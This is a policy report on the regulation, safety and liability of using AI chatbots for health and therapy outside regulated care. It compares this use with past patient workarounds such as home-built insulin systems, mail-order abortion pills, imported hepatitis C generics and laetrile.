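# Using AI for Health Care and Therapy Outside Regulated Channels: Safety, Liability and Regulation

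## Regulated care, and how AI chatbots came to be used outside it

People now take medical and psychological problems to AI systems that no regulator has approved for the purpose and no licensed professional oversees. Most of this happens on general-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some happens on therapy apps, which are chatbots that companies build or market for mental health support and usually sell as wellness products. People ask what a rash might be, whether a lab result matters, or how to get through a panic attack.

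A regulated channel is one in which a regulator has authorised the product, a licensed professional is responsible for the care, or both. Long before chatbots existed, patients went outside these channels, for instance by building their own insulin systems or ordering pills by post. This report uses "workaround" for any such route, legal or not, without implying blame. Asking a chatbot about a headache, for example, is legal. Most of the companies involved are American, as are most of the laws and polls on the subject.

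### What a regulated channel provides

Regulated care comes with four protections. One is product authorisation, in which a regulator reviews evidence before a company may sell a drug or a medical device. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this. Most software devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as one already on sale.

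Professional licensing applies to people. A state board decides who may practise medicine or psychology and can take their licences away. Therapists also work under professional codes. Palmer and Schwan (2025) summarise these in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* as duties to respect the patient's autonomy, do good and avoid harm, be fair, and be loyal and truthful.

A doctor who takes on a patient has a legal duty to treat her as a reasonably competent doctor would. If he fails to do so and she is injured, she can sue, and a court can award damages. Adverse event reporting rules require the maker of a medical device to tell the FDA when its product may have caused a death or serious injury. The FDA can then act on a pattern of similar reports that a doctor who saw only one case would be unlikely to notice.

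How many of these protections a patient gets depends on the kind of product. The best example of an authorised conversational device is UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Patients talk or type to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The law firm Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm, not the LLM, calculates insulin changes within a treatment plan that the patient's own doctor defines.

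| Protection | General-purpose chatbot | Therapy app sold for wellness | Authorised device (UpDoc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product authorisation | None | None | FDA clearance for a named use |
| Professional licensing | None | None, unless the company adds a human clinician | The software holds no licence, but a licensed doctor sets the plan |
| Legal duty of care | Unsettled; courts are hearing early cases | Unsettled | The doctor owes one to the patient; the maker faces product liability |
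| Adverse event reporting | No duty to report | FDA does not enforce one | Mandatory for the maker |

### The intended-use test

A product's place in that table depends more on what its maker intends it for than on what it can do. US law applies a four-step test.

1. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body.
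2. The FDA judges that intention objectively. Labels and advertisements count, but Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, point out that the agency may also use any "other relevant source". That includes the product's design, the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and what the company knows about how customers really use it.
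3. Some software then drops out of the definition. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software for a healthy lifestyle that has nothing to do with disease, and also certain software that advises clinicians.
4. Even where a product is a device, the FDA may decide not to enforce the rules against it because the risk is low. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion.

Suppose a 58-year-old woman types that she has had pressure in her chest for twenty minutes and feels sick. Two programs give her the same answer, that this could be a heart attack and she should call an ambulance now.

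The maker of one symptom checker sells it for judging whether chest pain is an emergency. That is a diagnostic purpose, so the product meets the definition of a device. The exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software does not apply because the product has nothing to do with a healthy lifestyle, and the exclusion for clinicians' software does not apply because the user is a patient. The FDA treats some heart-attack software as a device even when a doctor reads the output, such as a program that uses reported heart tracings and enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. The symptom checker's maker therefore needs clearance, must keep a quality system, and must file a report if the program tells a user to rest and she dies.

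The other program is a general-purpose chatbot, and it shows the woman with the chest pain the same words. *Health Care Without the Hospital*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the terms of both ChatGPT Health and Claude disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers and state that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. If the FDA accepts that statement, the analysis ends at the first step. No regulator checked the chatbot's answer in advance, and if it had been "probably indigestion", nobody would have had to report it to the FDA.

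Whether the European Union's Medical Device Regulation applies to a product also depends on the product's purpose, but the regulation determines that purpose only from the maker's labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, whereas US rules also allow other evidence. It requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also determine purpose from the maker's own material, but the UK has historically let makers certify much of the same software themselves.

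### The two guidances of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued its two documents explaining how it interprets the software exclusions. Neither binds the agency or anyone else, but companies plan around them. *Digital Health Policy* (2026), from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes them as a move towards deregulation and notes that both took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

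The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) matters most to therapy apps. It covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. The FDA does not intend to examine whether such a product is a device or, if it is one, to enforce premarket review or injury reporting. The changes from the 2019 version mostly concern wearables that estimate things like blood pressure, and FDA staff told industry in a webinar that the basic tenets had not changed.

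Whether an app falls under the policy therefore depends heavily on how its claims are worded. An app may claim to help people relax or manage stress, or that tracking sleep, work and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety", but it may not claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. A company can move its app into or out of the policy by editing its website, without changing the software. The FDA adds that a product's inclusion under the policy does not show that it is safe or effective.

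The low-risk condition should provide a second check, but it is poorly suited to judging conversation. The FDA asks whether a product is invasive, whether it is implanted, and whether it involves a technology that could endanger people without specific controls. Its examples are physical, and include sunlamps, lasers, implants and electrical stimulation of the brain. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thinking could arguably fail the third question, but the guidance gives no such example and does not mention AI.

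The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency lightly corrected on 29 January, deals with programs that advise clinicians. Software escapes the device definition if it meets all four criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
- it works from medical information of the kind that clinicians and patients ordinarily discuss
- it supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it
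- it lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely on the software

The main change in 2026 was that the FDA will generally leave alone a program that gives a clinician a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise qualifies.

The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a medical device. Read literally, that covers many chatbot conversations. But the agency then refers such products to its older policies, including its wellness policy, and the law firm Frier Levitt observes that the FDA document does not directly address medical chatbots. A company can still argue that its chatbot was never meant to give medical recommendations.

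### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

On 7 January 2026, the day after the guidances came out, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps, ask about test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Early access excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

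Martin and Peile, both students, argue that this sentence cannot settle the matter. They say OpenAI can expect people to use the product to avoid paying for a doctor's visit, and if it builds no guardrails against that use, the omission is part of the design. Because design is evidence of intended use, they conclude that ChatGPT Health is a device and the FDA should treat it as one. The law professor Sara Gerke, however, told The Verge that a maker's stated intended use is a key factor in classification, so companies that disclaim medical use will largely escape oversight even when people use the product medically.

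These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gerke describes what regulators do, while Martin and Peile describe what the FDA has the power to do. Martin and Peile's case is weakest where they infer intent from missing guardrails, since that reasoning would make any search engine a medical device. They answer that a health chatbot, unlike older sites such as WebMD, tailors its output to records the user has uploaded.

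OpenAI's statements are probably better evidence for their side. When the company opened the feature to US users generally in July 2026, its vice president of health products, Ashley Alexander, repeated that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. At the same briefing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, she said the latest models send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, a figure from OpenAI's own evaluations. That is a claim about triage, or judging how urgently someone needs care. A company that advertised the same figure for a symptom checker would struggle to deny that its product had a medical purpose.

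The July release also made it harder to separate the health feature from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had found that more than 70% of early testers kept having health conversations in the ordinary chat window, so it stopped requiring a separate space and let users bring their connected records into any conversation. If the FDA decided to regulate the health feature, it would now have to define where in ChatGPT that feature ends.

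### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has authorised no generative AI product, meaning one that composes its own text, for a mental health condition. Michelle Tarver, who runs its device centre, said so in November 2025, when the agency had authorised about 1,200 AI-enabled devices. The agency last updated its public list of these devices on 4 September 2026. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the list later that month and found 1,614 entries, still with no generative AI for mental health. Moen writes for an app maker, so he has an interest in the subject, but a separate count in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) found the same total, with 76% of the devices in radiology.

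People often overstate this as "no AI for mental health". The list includes six AI aids for diagnosing autism (Moen, 2026, *can a chatbot diagnose you?*), though none is a chatbot. The FDA has also cleared a few prescription software treatments that are not conversational AI. The newest, Motivista, was cleared in July 2026 for use alongside clinician-managed care for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. In August the agency asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices.

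### Who uses chatbots for health, and why

The most detailed recent survey is by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, which polled a representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. KFF (2026) found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, with 29% using it for physical health and 16% for mental health. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%), although search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results.

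Use of AI for health information is growing fast. In KFF's *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), published in June, 29% of adults reported using AI this way at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. A larger survey by West Health and Gallup, with more than 5,500 respondents, found that one in four adults did so, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Gallup collected its answers in the last three months of 2025, and the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results is not evidence of a trend.

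OpenAI reported 230 million people a week asking health and wellness questions in January 2026 and more than 300 million by July. It based the January figure on de-identified conversations from around the world. "Wellness" includes diet and workout plans, and outsiders cannot check the count. The figures give a sense of scale but cannot be compared with a poll of American adults.

Younger and uninsured adults are more likely than others to use AI for emotional support. In KFF's spring poll, 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for their mental health or emotional wellbeing in the past year, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. The share was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults. Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) reported it more often than White adults (12%). These groups overlap, since younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack insurance, and KFF's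 figures do not separate the effects of age, race and insurance. Use for physical health did not differ by race or insurance. Not all of the mental health use resembles therapy. Of all adults, 11% had looked for coping skills or advice, and 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion.

Convenience is the reason people give most often for using AI for health. Among those who had done so, 65% called quick or immediate information a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and 18% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Both reasons were much more common among people with the least access to care. The lack of a provider or an appointment was cited by 38% of users under 30, and cost by 32% of users in households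 earning under $40,000. In the Gallup survey, 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not.

Shame is harder to measure. The closest look at it is *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a study of 395 users of the therapy app Ash. Two of its four authors work for the company behind the app. About 19% of the users described shame or stigma as a barrier to seeing a human therapist, 18% described trouble getting access, and 24% described cost. People who mentioned shame rated Ash nearly half a point more helpful on a five-point scale. Cost made no clear difference to the ratings, but people who mentioned it used the app for 70% more sessions. Respondents came from the app's mailing list and had chosen to write free-text answers, and roughly three-quarters had already tried therapy, so the study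 shows what appeals to people who like Ash but little about the general public.

People's actions after the conversation matter more for safety than their reasons for starting it. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Of those who had asked about their mental health, only 42% followed up with a mental health professional. Some of the people who didn't follow up had nothing that needed a professional. Others may have gone without care that would have helped them, but the poll results don't show which people were in which group.

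## Past workarounds that helped their users

*Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* (Wexler, 2022) describes people with depression who build electrical brain stimulators from nine-volt batteries, people with stubborn gut infections who transplant other people's stool into themselves, and transgender people who get hormones without a doctor. In surveys of transgender people in five countries, 20% to 80% had done so. Wexler finds four conditions behind these movements: patients who are frustrated with their care, a treatment they cannot get, online forums where they can swap information, and a therapy simple enough to make or buy.

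Little outcome data exists for most such practices. Home-built insulin systems, abortion pills by post and imported hepatitis C drugs are exceptions, partly because an organisation or well-organised community kept records of each. Workarounds with that kind of organisation are probably safer than most, so the results below are closer to the best case than to the average.

### Home-built insulin delivery

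In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. Patients have to take insulin for life. Too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can cause loss of consciousness and death. By 2014, patients could wear an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, which reads glucose through a sensor under the skin. But they had to check the monitor and adjust the pump themselves, day and night.

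No company sold a system that raised and lowered insulin automatically until the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in September 2016, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021). Even then, many patients could not get the device or did not want it. *Prescribing unapproved medical devices* (Roberts, Moore and Quigley, 2021) puts its UK price at about £3,730, plus £1,500 or more a year for supplies. Some National Health Service (NHS) patients did not meet the clinical criteria, the paper adds, and others disliked being unable to change the settings.

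Dana Lewis, a patient who had, in her words, "no medical or technology background whatsoever", documented how she built her own system in a blog that Pannunzio, Kleinsmann and colleagues (2024) discuss in *From digital health to learning health systems*. She and Scott Leibrand had it working in December 2014 and founded OpenAPS, which gives the design away. Other volunteers produced Loop, which runs on an iPhone, and AndroidAPS. All three run the same kind of control loop:

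1. The monitor measures glucose every few minutes and sends the reading to a phone or small computer.
2. Software predicts where glucose is heading, using recent readings, the insulin already delivered and the carbohydrates the user has entered.
3. The software compares the prediction with the user's target and tells the pump to raise or lower the background flow of insulin.
4. The next reading shows the effect, and the cycle starts again.

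The user still has to enter information about meals. Nobody sells these systems. Users assemble the software from free online instructions, and volunteers write the code, fix bugs and answer questions.

Loop alone had up to 9,000 users worldwide by early 2020. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 Americans aged 1 to 71 for six months after they started using it. The participants were not typical patients, as most already controlled their glucose well and 86% had a university degree or, for children, a parent with one. Of those who gave their income, 70% had a household income of at least $100,000.

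The usual measure of glucose control is time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Among these users it rose from 67% to 73%. Severe hypoglycaemia, meaning an episode the person could not treat without help, fell from 181 events per 100 person-years to 18.7. No participant had confirmed ketoacidosis.

The evidence for that tenfold fall in severe episodes is weaker than it looks. Participants reported the earlier episodes from memory, whereas during the study they answered weekly prompts and the researchers accepted only events that met a strict definition. Some people may also have started Loop because they had just had a bad few months, and would have improved anyway. The analysis also left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they sent too little data or none. A further 62 stopped sending data partway through, and nobody knows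 whether they had stopped using Loop.

A randomised trial removes most of the first problem, because chance, not enthusiasm, decides who gets the system. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports such a trial from New Zealand, known as CREATE. The trial randomly assigned 97 patients, 48 of them children, to a version of AndroidAPS or to a pump and monitor without automation. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% in the AndroidAPS group and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours 21 minutes a day. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. Two people left the AndroidAPS group because of connection problems.

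Boughton and Hovorka report nearly the same gain for a commercial system, Tandem's Control-IQ, whose users went from 61% to 71% in a six-month trial.

CREATE also gives some evidence that people who aren't enthusiasts can manage such a system. Only 6% of the children and 18% of the adults had used automated insulin delivery before, according to MDedge's *'DIY' artificial pancreas systems found to be safe, effective* (2022). The trial's senior researcher, Martin de Bock, told Healio, in *DIY artificial pancreas increases time in range vs. pump therapy* (2022), that people who called themselves technophobic had no problems with it, which he credited to good support and education. But everyone in the trial had already used a pump for at least six months, and everyone in the AndroidAPS group used the same pump and monitor. People who build at home choose their own parts and software versions,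 so the trial is better evidence for the algorithm than for home assembly.

A trial of this size also could not rule out rare harm. Forty-four people using a system for 24 weeks adds up to about 20 years of use. Seeing no severe events in that time is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per 100 person-years, not far below the rate Lum and colleagues found among Loop users at home.

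Home-built systems do fail. The problems Loop users reported most often were lost connections (27% of reported issues) and broken hardware (10%), and Lum and colleagues attributed one of the 51 severe low-glucose events in their study to Loop itself. In the best-known failure, a patient overdosed on insulin and needed medical attention after combining an illegally marketed glucose monitoring system with an unauthorised automated dosing system. After learning of the overdose, the FDA warned patients in 2019 against unauthorised diabetes devices. The trade publication AJMC reported in *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas* that nobody was sure how the malfunction happened. Developers of the three home-built systems replied that it had occurred outside the US and that the patient had recovered.

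A false reading from the monitor could have caused the overdose even if the dosing software worked as designed. The case is therefore weak evidence against the software and somewhat stronger evidence against adding a part that nobody has checked. It also doesn't show how often such overdoses happen. A home-built system has no manufacturer with a duty to report injuries, so the FDA and the developers could only ask users to report them.

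The FDA did not act against the developers, who were giving their software away. Tidepool, a California nonprofit, announced in 2018 that it would seek FDA clearance for a version of Loop. It supported its application with the observational study of Loop users, according to the consultancy Innolitics, and the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023.

Tidepool said at the time that it could not release the cleared app until the FDA had also cleared another company's pump to work with it. Medtronic and Tidepool then dropped their joint project, and the pump maker Insulet put its resources into its own system, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. Volunteers had written the first version of Loop in 2015, and the algorithm finally reached the market in the twiist, a Sequel Med Tech system that the FDA cleared in 2024. The twiist is now on sale across the US, HME News reports in *Sequel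 Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*.

### Abortion pills by post

The barriers here were mostly legal and financial. *Factors Associated With Use of an Online Telemedicine Service* lists state laws that forced clinics to close or imposed waiting periods, ultrasounds and parental consent, and a federal ban on funding almost all abortions. The FDA also required patients to collect mifepristone, one of the two medication abortion drugs, in person.

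Aid Access, a nonprofit founded by the doctor Rebecca Gomperts, began mailing abortion pills to Americans in 2018. A woman fills in an online form about her pregnancy and medical history. A doctor checks it for reasons she should not take the drugs, then prescribes mifepristone and misoprostol, which a partner organisation mails to her. *The economic context of pursuing online medication abortion in the United States* notes that users also receive a guide to what to expect and the signs of complications. A helpdesk without clinical staff answers questions. The service operates outside the US health system, and no clinic examines the patient or checks on her afterwards.

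The service received 57,506 requests from the US in its first two years. Aiken, Romanova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety and effectiveness of self-managed medication abortion provided using online telemedicine*, studied all 4,584 people in the US to whom the service mailed pills between March 2018 and March 2019. Most were under 30, and about nine in ten had not had an ultrasound. Unlike the Loop users, they were often short of money. Of those who answered questions about their experience, 62% had difficulty affording the full donation, then $90.

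Four weeks after the pills arrived, the service asked each person what had happened, and 70% replied. Of these, 389 had not taken the pills, most often because they had miscarried, gone to a clinic or decided to continue the pregnancy. The other 2,797 had taken them:

| Outcome among those who took the pills | All | Under 10 weeks pregnant | 10 weeks or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer pregnant | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
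| No longer pregnant, without surgery | 96.4% | 97.1% | 92.1% |
| Blood transfusion or intravenous antibiotics | 1.0% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

The service received no reports of deaths, and its success rate was close to that in clinics. Serious adverse events were more common than in clinic studies, but Aiken and colleagues could not check whether each treatment was necessary, and they suspect that hospitals gave some antibiotics as a precaution.

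The main weakness is that 1,398 people did not reply. They were slightly younger and less likely to have children, but their pregnancies were no further advanced. A rough calculation, assuming that the same proportion of them took the pills, shows that the main result holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions. If serious events were five times as common among them, the overall rate would rise from 1.0% to about 2.2%. If failures were three times as common, the success rate would fall from 96.4% to about 94%.

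This reassurance does not extend to deaths, because a person who had died could not fill in the form and the researchers depended on relatives, the authorities or the press to tell the service. Aiken and colleagues say they could not rule out deaths among those who never replied.

The results also apply only to people who passed the doctor's check and answered honestly, because the check screened out anyone who disclosed a reason not to take the drugs. The study had no control group, and the right comparison is disputable, since some users might otherwise have reached a clinic and others would have continued the pregnancy or tried something more dangerous. The authors are not neutral, since Gomperts is one of them, two others had worked for Aid Access, and the service supplied the data. Outside funders paid for the study and had no say in it.

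Delay was the most measurable failure. The service accepted requests only up to 10 weeks of pregnancy, but delivery could take one to three weeks, and 14% of those who took the pills did so at 10 weeks or later, when complications were nearly three times as common. Users also risked prosecution. Aiken and colleagues count 24 prosecutions for alleged self-managed abortion since 2000, although most states did not prohibit it.

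In 2021 the FDA permanently dropped the requirement to collect mifepristone in person, which let American clinics legally offer a similar service. But at least 19 states already banned telemedicine for medication abortion, and those states had the highest rates of requests to Aid Access. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson* later allowed states to restrict abortion much further.

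### Imported hepatitis C drugs

Hepatitis C is a viral infection that can destroy the liver over decades. From 2013, pills called direct-acting antivirals cured more than 95% of patients in 8 to 12 weeks, but few health systems would pay their price for every patient. *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment* (Douglass, Pedrana and colleagues, 2018) reports that a course of the leading drug, sofosbuvir, cost $900 in Egypt and $95,000 in the US in 2013. The cost of manufacturing a course was later estimated at $47. In one review of 35 European countries and jurisdictions, 46% limited treatment to patients with a certain degree of liver scarring. The UK's NHS told patients who did not qualify to wait, according to a patient's account in *The Lived Experience of Inequalities in the Provision of Treatment*.

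Many countries let people import up to three months of medicine for their own use, which is long enough to cure hepatitis C. Buyers' clubs, which HIV patients had used earlier, acted as patients' agents and found suppliers of generic drugs, often in India. The best documented is FixHepC in Australia, through which a patient with a prescription could import a 12-week course for about $1,000. The club arranged laboratory tests to confirm that the drugs contained the right amount of active ingredient, as aidsmap reports in *Generic hepatitis C drugs purchased online achieve high cure rates*.

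Its users could not afford treatment at home or had been refused it by their health system because of cost, according to a later aidsmap report, *Generic hepatitis C drugs continue to produce high cure rates*. They still needed $1,000 and a doctor willing to prescribe. Hepatitis C is most common among people who inject drugs, many of whom would have had neither.

Doctors count a patient as cured if a blood test finds no virus 12 weeks after treatment ends. The early evidence came from only four weeks after treatment, when 96% of 419 Australian importers had no detectable virus, according to interim results reported by The Pharmaceutical Journal in 2016. The researchers called this comparable to results from the phase III trials, the large trials that companies run to win approval. A larger analysis of importers, in the *Journal of Virus Eradication*, put the 12-week cure rate at 99%, according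 to the summary on the blog Hepatitis C New Drugs (2017). That figure covers patients "evaluated to date", so it leaves out anyone who had not yet had the test or never went for it.

That omission probably matters little for FixHepC. Hep Magazine's *Generic Hepatitis C Drugs Bought Online Show High Cure Rates* (2016) reports that researchers had follow-up data on 438 of 448 users and found cure rates comparable to those of the brand-name drugs. *Effectiveness of generic direct-acting agents for the treatment of hepatitis C* (Perazzo, Castro and colleagues, 2019) pooled 19 studies of generics with 57,433 patients. It found that 98% of patients who completed treatment and testing as planned were cured, as were 96% of all who started treatment. Most of those patients did not use buyers' clubs, so the analysis is stronger evidence for the drugs than for the clubs.

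Self-selection is less of a worry than in the other two cases because chronic hepatitis C rarely clears without treatment, and wealth or determination cannot cure it without a working drug. Those traits can still help people take every pill, and club members may have had healthier livers than patients treated in hospitals.

The clubs' clearest failure was how few people they reached. Some countries forbid doctors to prescribe unlicensed medicines, and Douglass and colleagues object that personal import leaves treatment to individual initiative when the aim should be to stop the virus spreading. Australia's later subsidised programme reached more people. After long negotiations on price, the government began subsidising the brand-name drugs in March 2016 for all patients, regardless of liver damage or drug use. By June 2017 about 43,360 people, 19% of Australians with hepatitis C, had received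 treatment, and each paid A$120 or less. Douglass and colleagues attribute the deal to the government's bargaining over volume, so the clubs may have had little to do with it.

Switzerland also lifted its insurance limits in 2017, but *Access to unauthorized hepatitis C generics* notes that many vulnerable or uninsured people there still could not afford the drugs. Personal import remained legal for them.

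### What the three cases have in common

In all three cases, users largely knew what they were taking or wearing. Most home-built insulin systems link commercial pumps and monitors through code anyone can read. Aid Access mailed two drugs with a long record in clinics, and FixHepC had its generics tested. People who do their own stool transplants know less about what they are receiving, because donor stool varies and can carry infections. Even in a clinical trial, where doctors screen donors, one patient died in 2019 and another fell seriously ill after receiving stool that carried drug-resistant bacteria.

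Users could also find out whether the treatment had worked. People with diabetes could tell within minutes from a glucose monitor. A woman can usually tell whether her pregnancy has ended, and Aiken and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which patients' own assessments were no worse than follow-up in a clinic. Hepatitis C causes few symptoms for years, so those patients needed a laboratory blood test, but its result is clear. This matters for safety as well as for research, because a person who can see that a treatment has failed can seek another. Among Aid Access users, 72 went on to have a surgical procedure. It is harder to tell whether a home-made brain stimulator has relieved depression, because mood rises and falls for many reasons.

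Finally, users had people to ask for help. Insulin users had online communities, Aid Access users had its doctor and helpdesk, and FixHepC monitored its patients remotely. Regulated care was usually close by too. More than 98% of the Aid Access users who replied lived within an hour of a hospital. None of the studies compared people who had such support with people who did not, so how much it helped is unknown. De Bock's view that support was essential in CREATE is plausible, but his trial could not test it because everyone who used the system received support.

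## Past workarounds that injured their users

The users in the last three cases mostly wanted standard medicine and could not get it. Other people use workarounds because they distrust it. Wexler notes that 45% of respondents in one survey of automated insulin users had a professional background in science or medicine, whereas users of alternative medicine tend to fear that standard treatment will harm them. That fear may lead patients to refuse treatment, such as chemotherapy they think is poison, while patients who build their own insulin systems still take insulin.

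Workarounds can injure people by three routes:

- Bad product: the product is toxic or contaminated, or does not contain what its label states.
- Misuse: the product would be acceptable if people used it properly, but someone takes the wrong dose or has a condition that makes it dangerous.
- Replacement: the product may be harmless, but the patient uses it instead of a treatment that works. The result is forgone care.

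### Laetrile

Laetrile is a drug made from amygdalin, a chemical in apricot kernels that can release cyanide. Promoters claimed that the cyanide would kill cancer cells and spare healthy ones. The drug became popular in the US in the 1950s, and by 1978 more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken it. The FDA never approved it, but 27 states had legalised its use by January 1982, according to NZPA's *Laetrile 'not effective' as cancer cure*. Shipping it across state lines remained illegal under federal law.

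Cancer patients sued to stop the government from blocking shipments. A federal appeals court sided with those who were terminally ill, reasoning that tests of safety and effectiveness had "no reasonable application" to them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), holding that Congress had made no exception for dying patients and that judges should not invent one. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that a drug is unsafe for anyone, dying or not, if its possible benefit does not offset its potential to injure. He also warned that doctors often cannot tell in advance which cancer patients are terminal, and that replacing conventional therapy with a useless drug can do irreversible damage.

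The National Cancer Institute had meanwhile asked doctors across the country to send in cases where laetrile had worked. It received 93, and an expert panel found that tumours had shrunk in six. The institute then paid for a clinical trial. Moertel, Fleming and colleagues (1982) reported it in *A Clinical Trial of Amygdalin (Laetrile) in the Treatment of Human Cancer*.

In the trial, doctors gave laetrile to 178 patients with advanced cancer whom no standard treatment was likely to help. Most were in good general condition, and a third had never had chemotherapy, so promoters could not blame earlier treatment for the result. Patients had daily injections for three weeks and then took tablets, along with the diet, enzymes and vitamins that laetrile clinics used. According to CAM-Cancer, a project that reviews evidence on complementary therapies, the standard dose was 4.5 grams per square metre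 of body surface by injection, then half a gram by mouth three times a day. A smaller group received higher doses.

One of the 175 patients with assessable results had a tumour that shrank, and the improvement lasted ten weeks. Cancer had grown in just over half of the patients by the end of the injections and in every patient within seven months. The trial had no control group, so it could not show whether laetrile lengthened or shortened life. It could still test whether laetrile shrank tumours, because advanced tumours rarely shrink untreated. If laetrile shrank them in 5% of patients, the chance of seeing one response or none among 175 would be about 1 in 800.

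Several patients taking laetrile had symptoms of cyanide poisoning or blood cyanide levels approaching the lethal range. Tablets are more dangerous than injections because gut bacteria break down amygdalin and release cyanide, which stops cells from using oxygen. In an earlier study of six patients, two developed symptoms of poisoning while taking laetrile by mouth, according to CAM-Cancer. Laetrile could therefore poison patients as well as replace better treatments.

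Chad Green, a young boy with leukaemia, suffered both kinds of harm. Chemotherapy had put his cancer into remission, but his parents stopped it and gave him laetrile. A Massachusetts court ordered them to resume treatment after hearing evidence that he had low-grade cyanide poisoning. They took him to Mexico and again stopped his chemotherapy, and he died there in October 1979.

### What replacing cancer treatment costs

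The laetrile trial could not measure the harm of replacing effective treatment, because its patients had no such treatment to give up. The best estimate of that harm comes from *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (2018), by Skyler Johnson and three colleagues at Yale. They searched a national cancer registry for people with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs, who had chosen alternative medicine without surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy or hormone treatment. They found 281 and matched 280 with 560 conventionally treated patients who had the same cancer at the same stage and were similar in age, race, insurance and other illnesses.

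| Cancer | Alive after five years, alternative medicine only | Alive after five years, conventional treatment | Relative risk of death (hazard ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 54.7% | 78.3% | 2.5 |
| Breast | 58.1% | 86.6% | 5.7 |
| Colorectal | 32.7% | 79.4% | 4.6 |
| Lung | 19.9% | 41.3% | 2.2 |
| Prostate | 86.2% | 91.5% | No clear difference |

These patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap. Some would make alternative medicine look worse than it is. Patients who refused surgery may have had more advanced disease than their records showed, because surgeons often find that a cancer has spread further than scans suggested. They may also have refused care for other conditions. Other differences would make alternative medicine look better than it is. Before matching, its users were richer and had fewer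 other illnesses, and some probably began conventional treatment later, which the registry would not have recorded.

The pattern across cancers is good evidence that missing treatment caused most of the deaths. The survival gap is largest for breast and colorectal cancer, which surgery often cures, and small for prostate cancer, which usually grows so slowly that treatment makes little difference within five years. If users of alternative medicine were simply less healthy, the gap should be more even across cancers.

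A second study by the same team in 2018 found that people who combined complementary medicine with at least some conventional treatment had about twice the risk of death. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for delayed or refused treatment. Neither study shows how many laetrile users died this way, because the registry does not name the remedies.

### Ephedra and the supplement disclaimer

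In the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, the US Congress exempted vitamins, herbs and similar products from the review that drugs must pass before sale. The law works as follows:

1. A company can sell a supplement without FDA approval. If an ingredient is new to the market, the company must notify the agency 75 days ahead.
2. The label may claim that the product affects the body, such as "boosts metabolism", but not that it treats a disease.
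3. A label with such a claim must add that the FDA has not evaluated it and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease".
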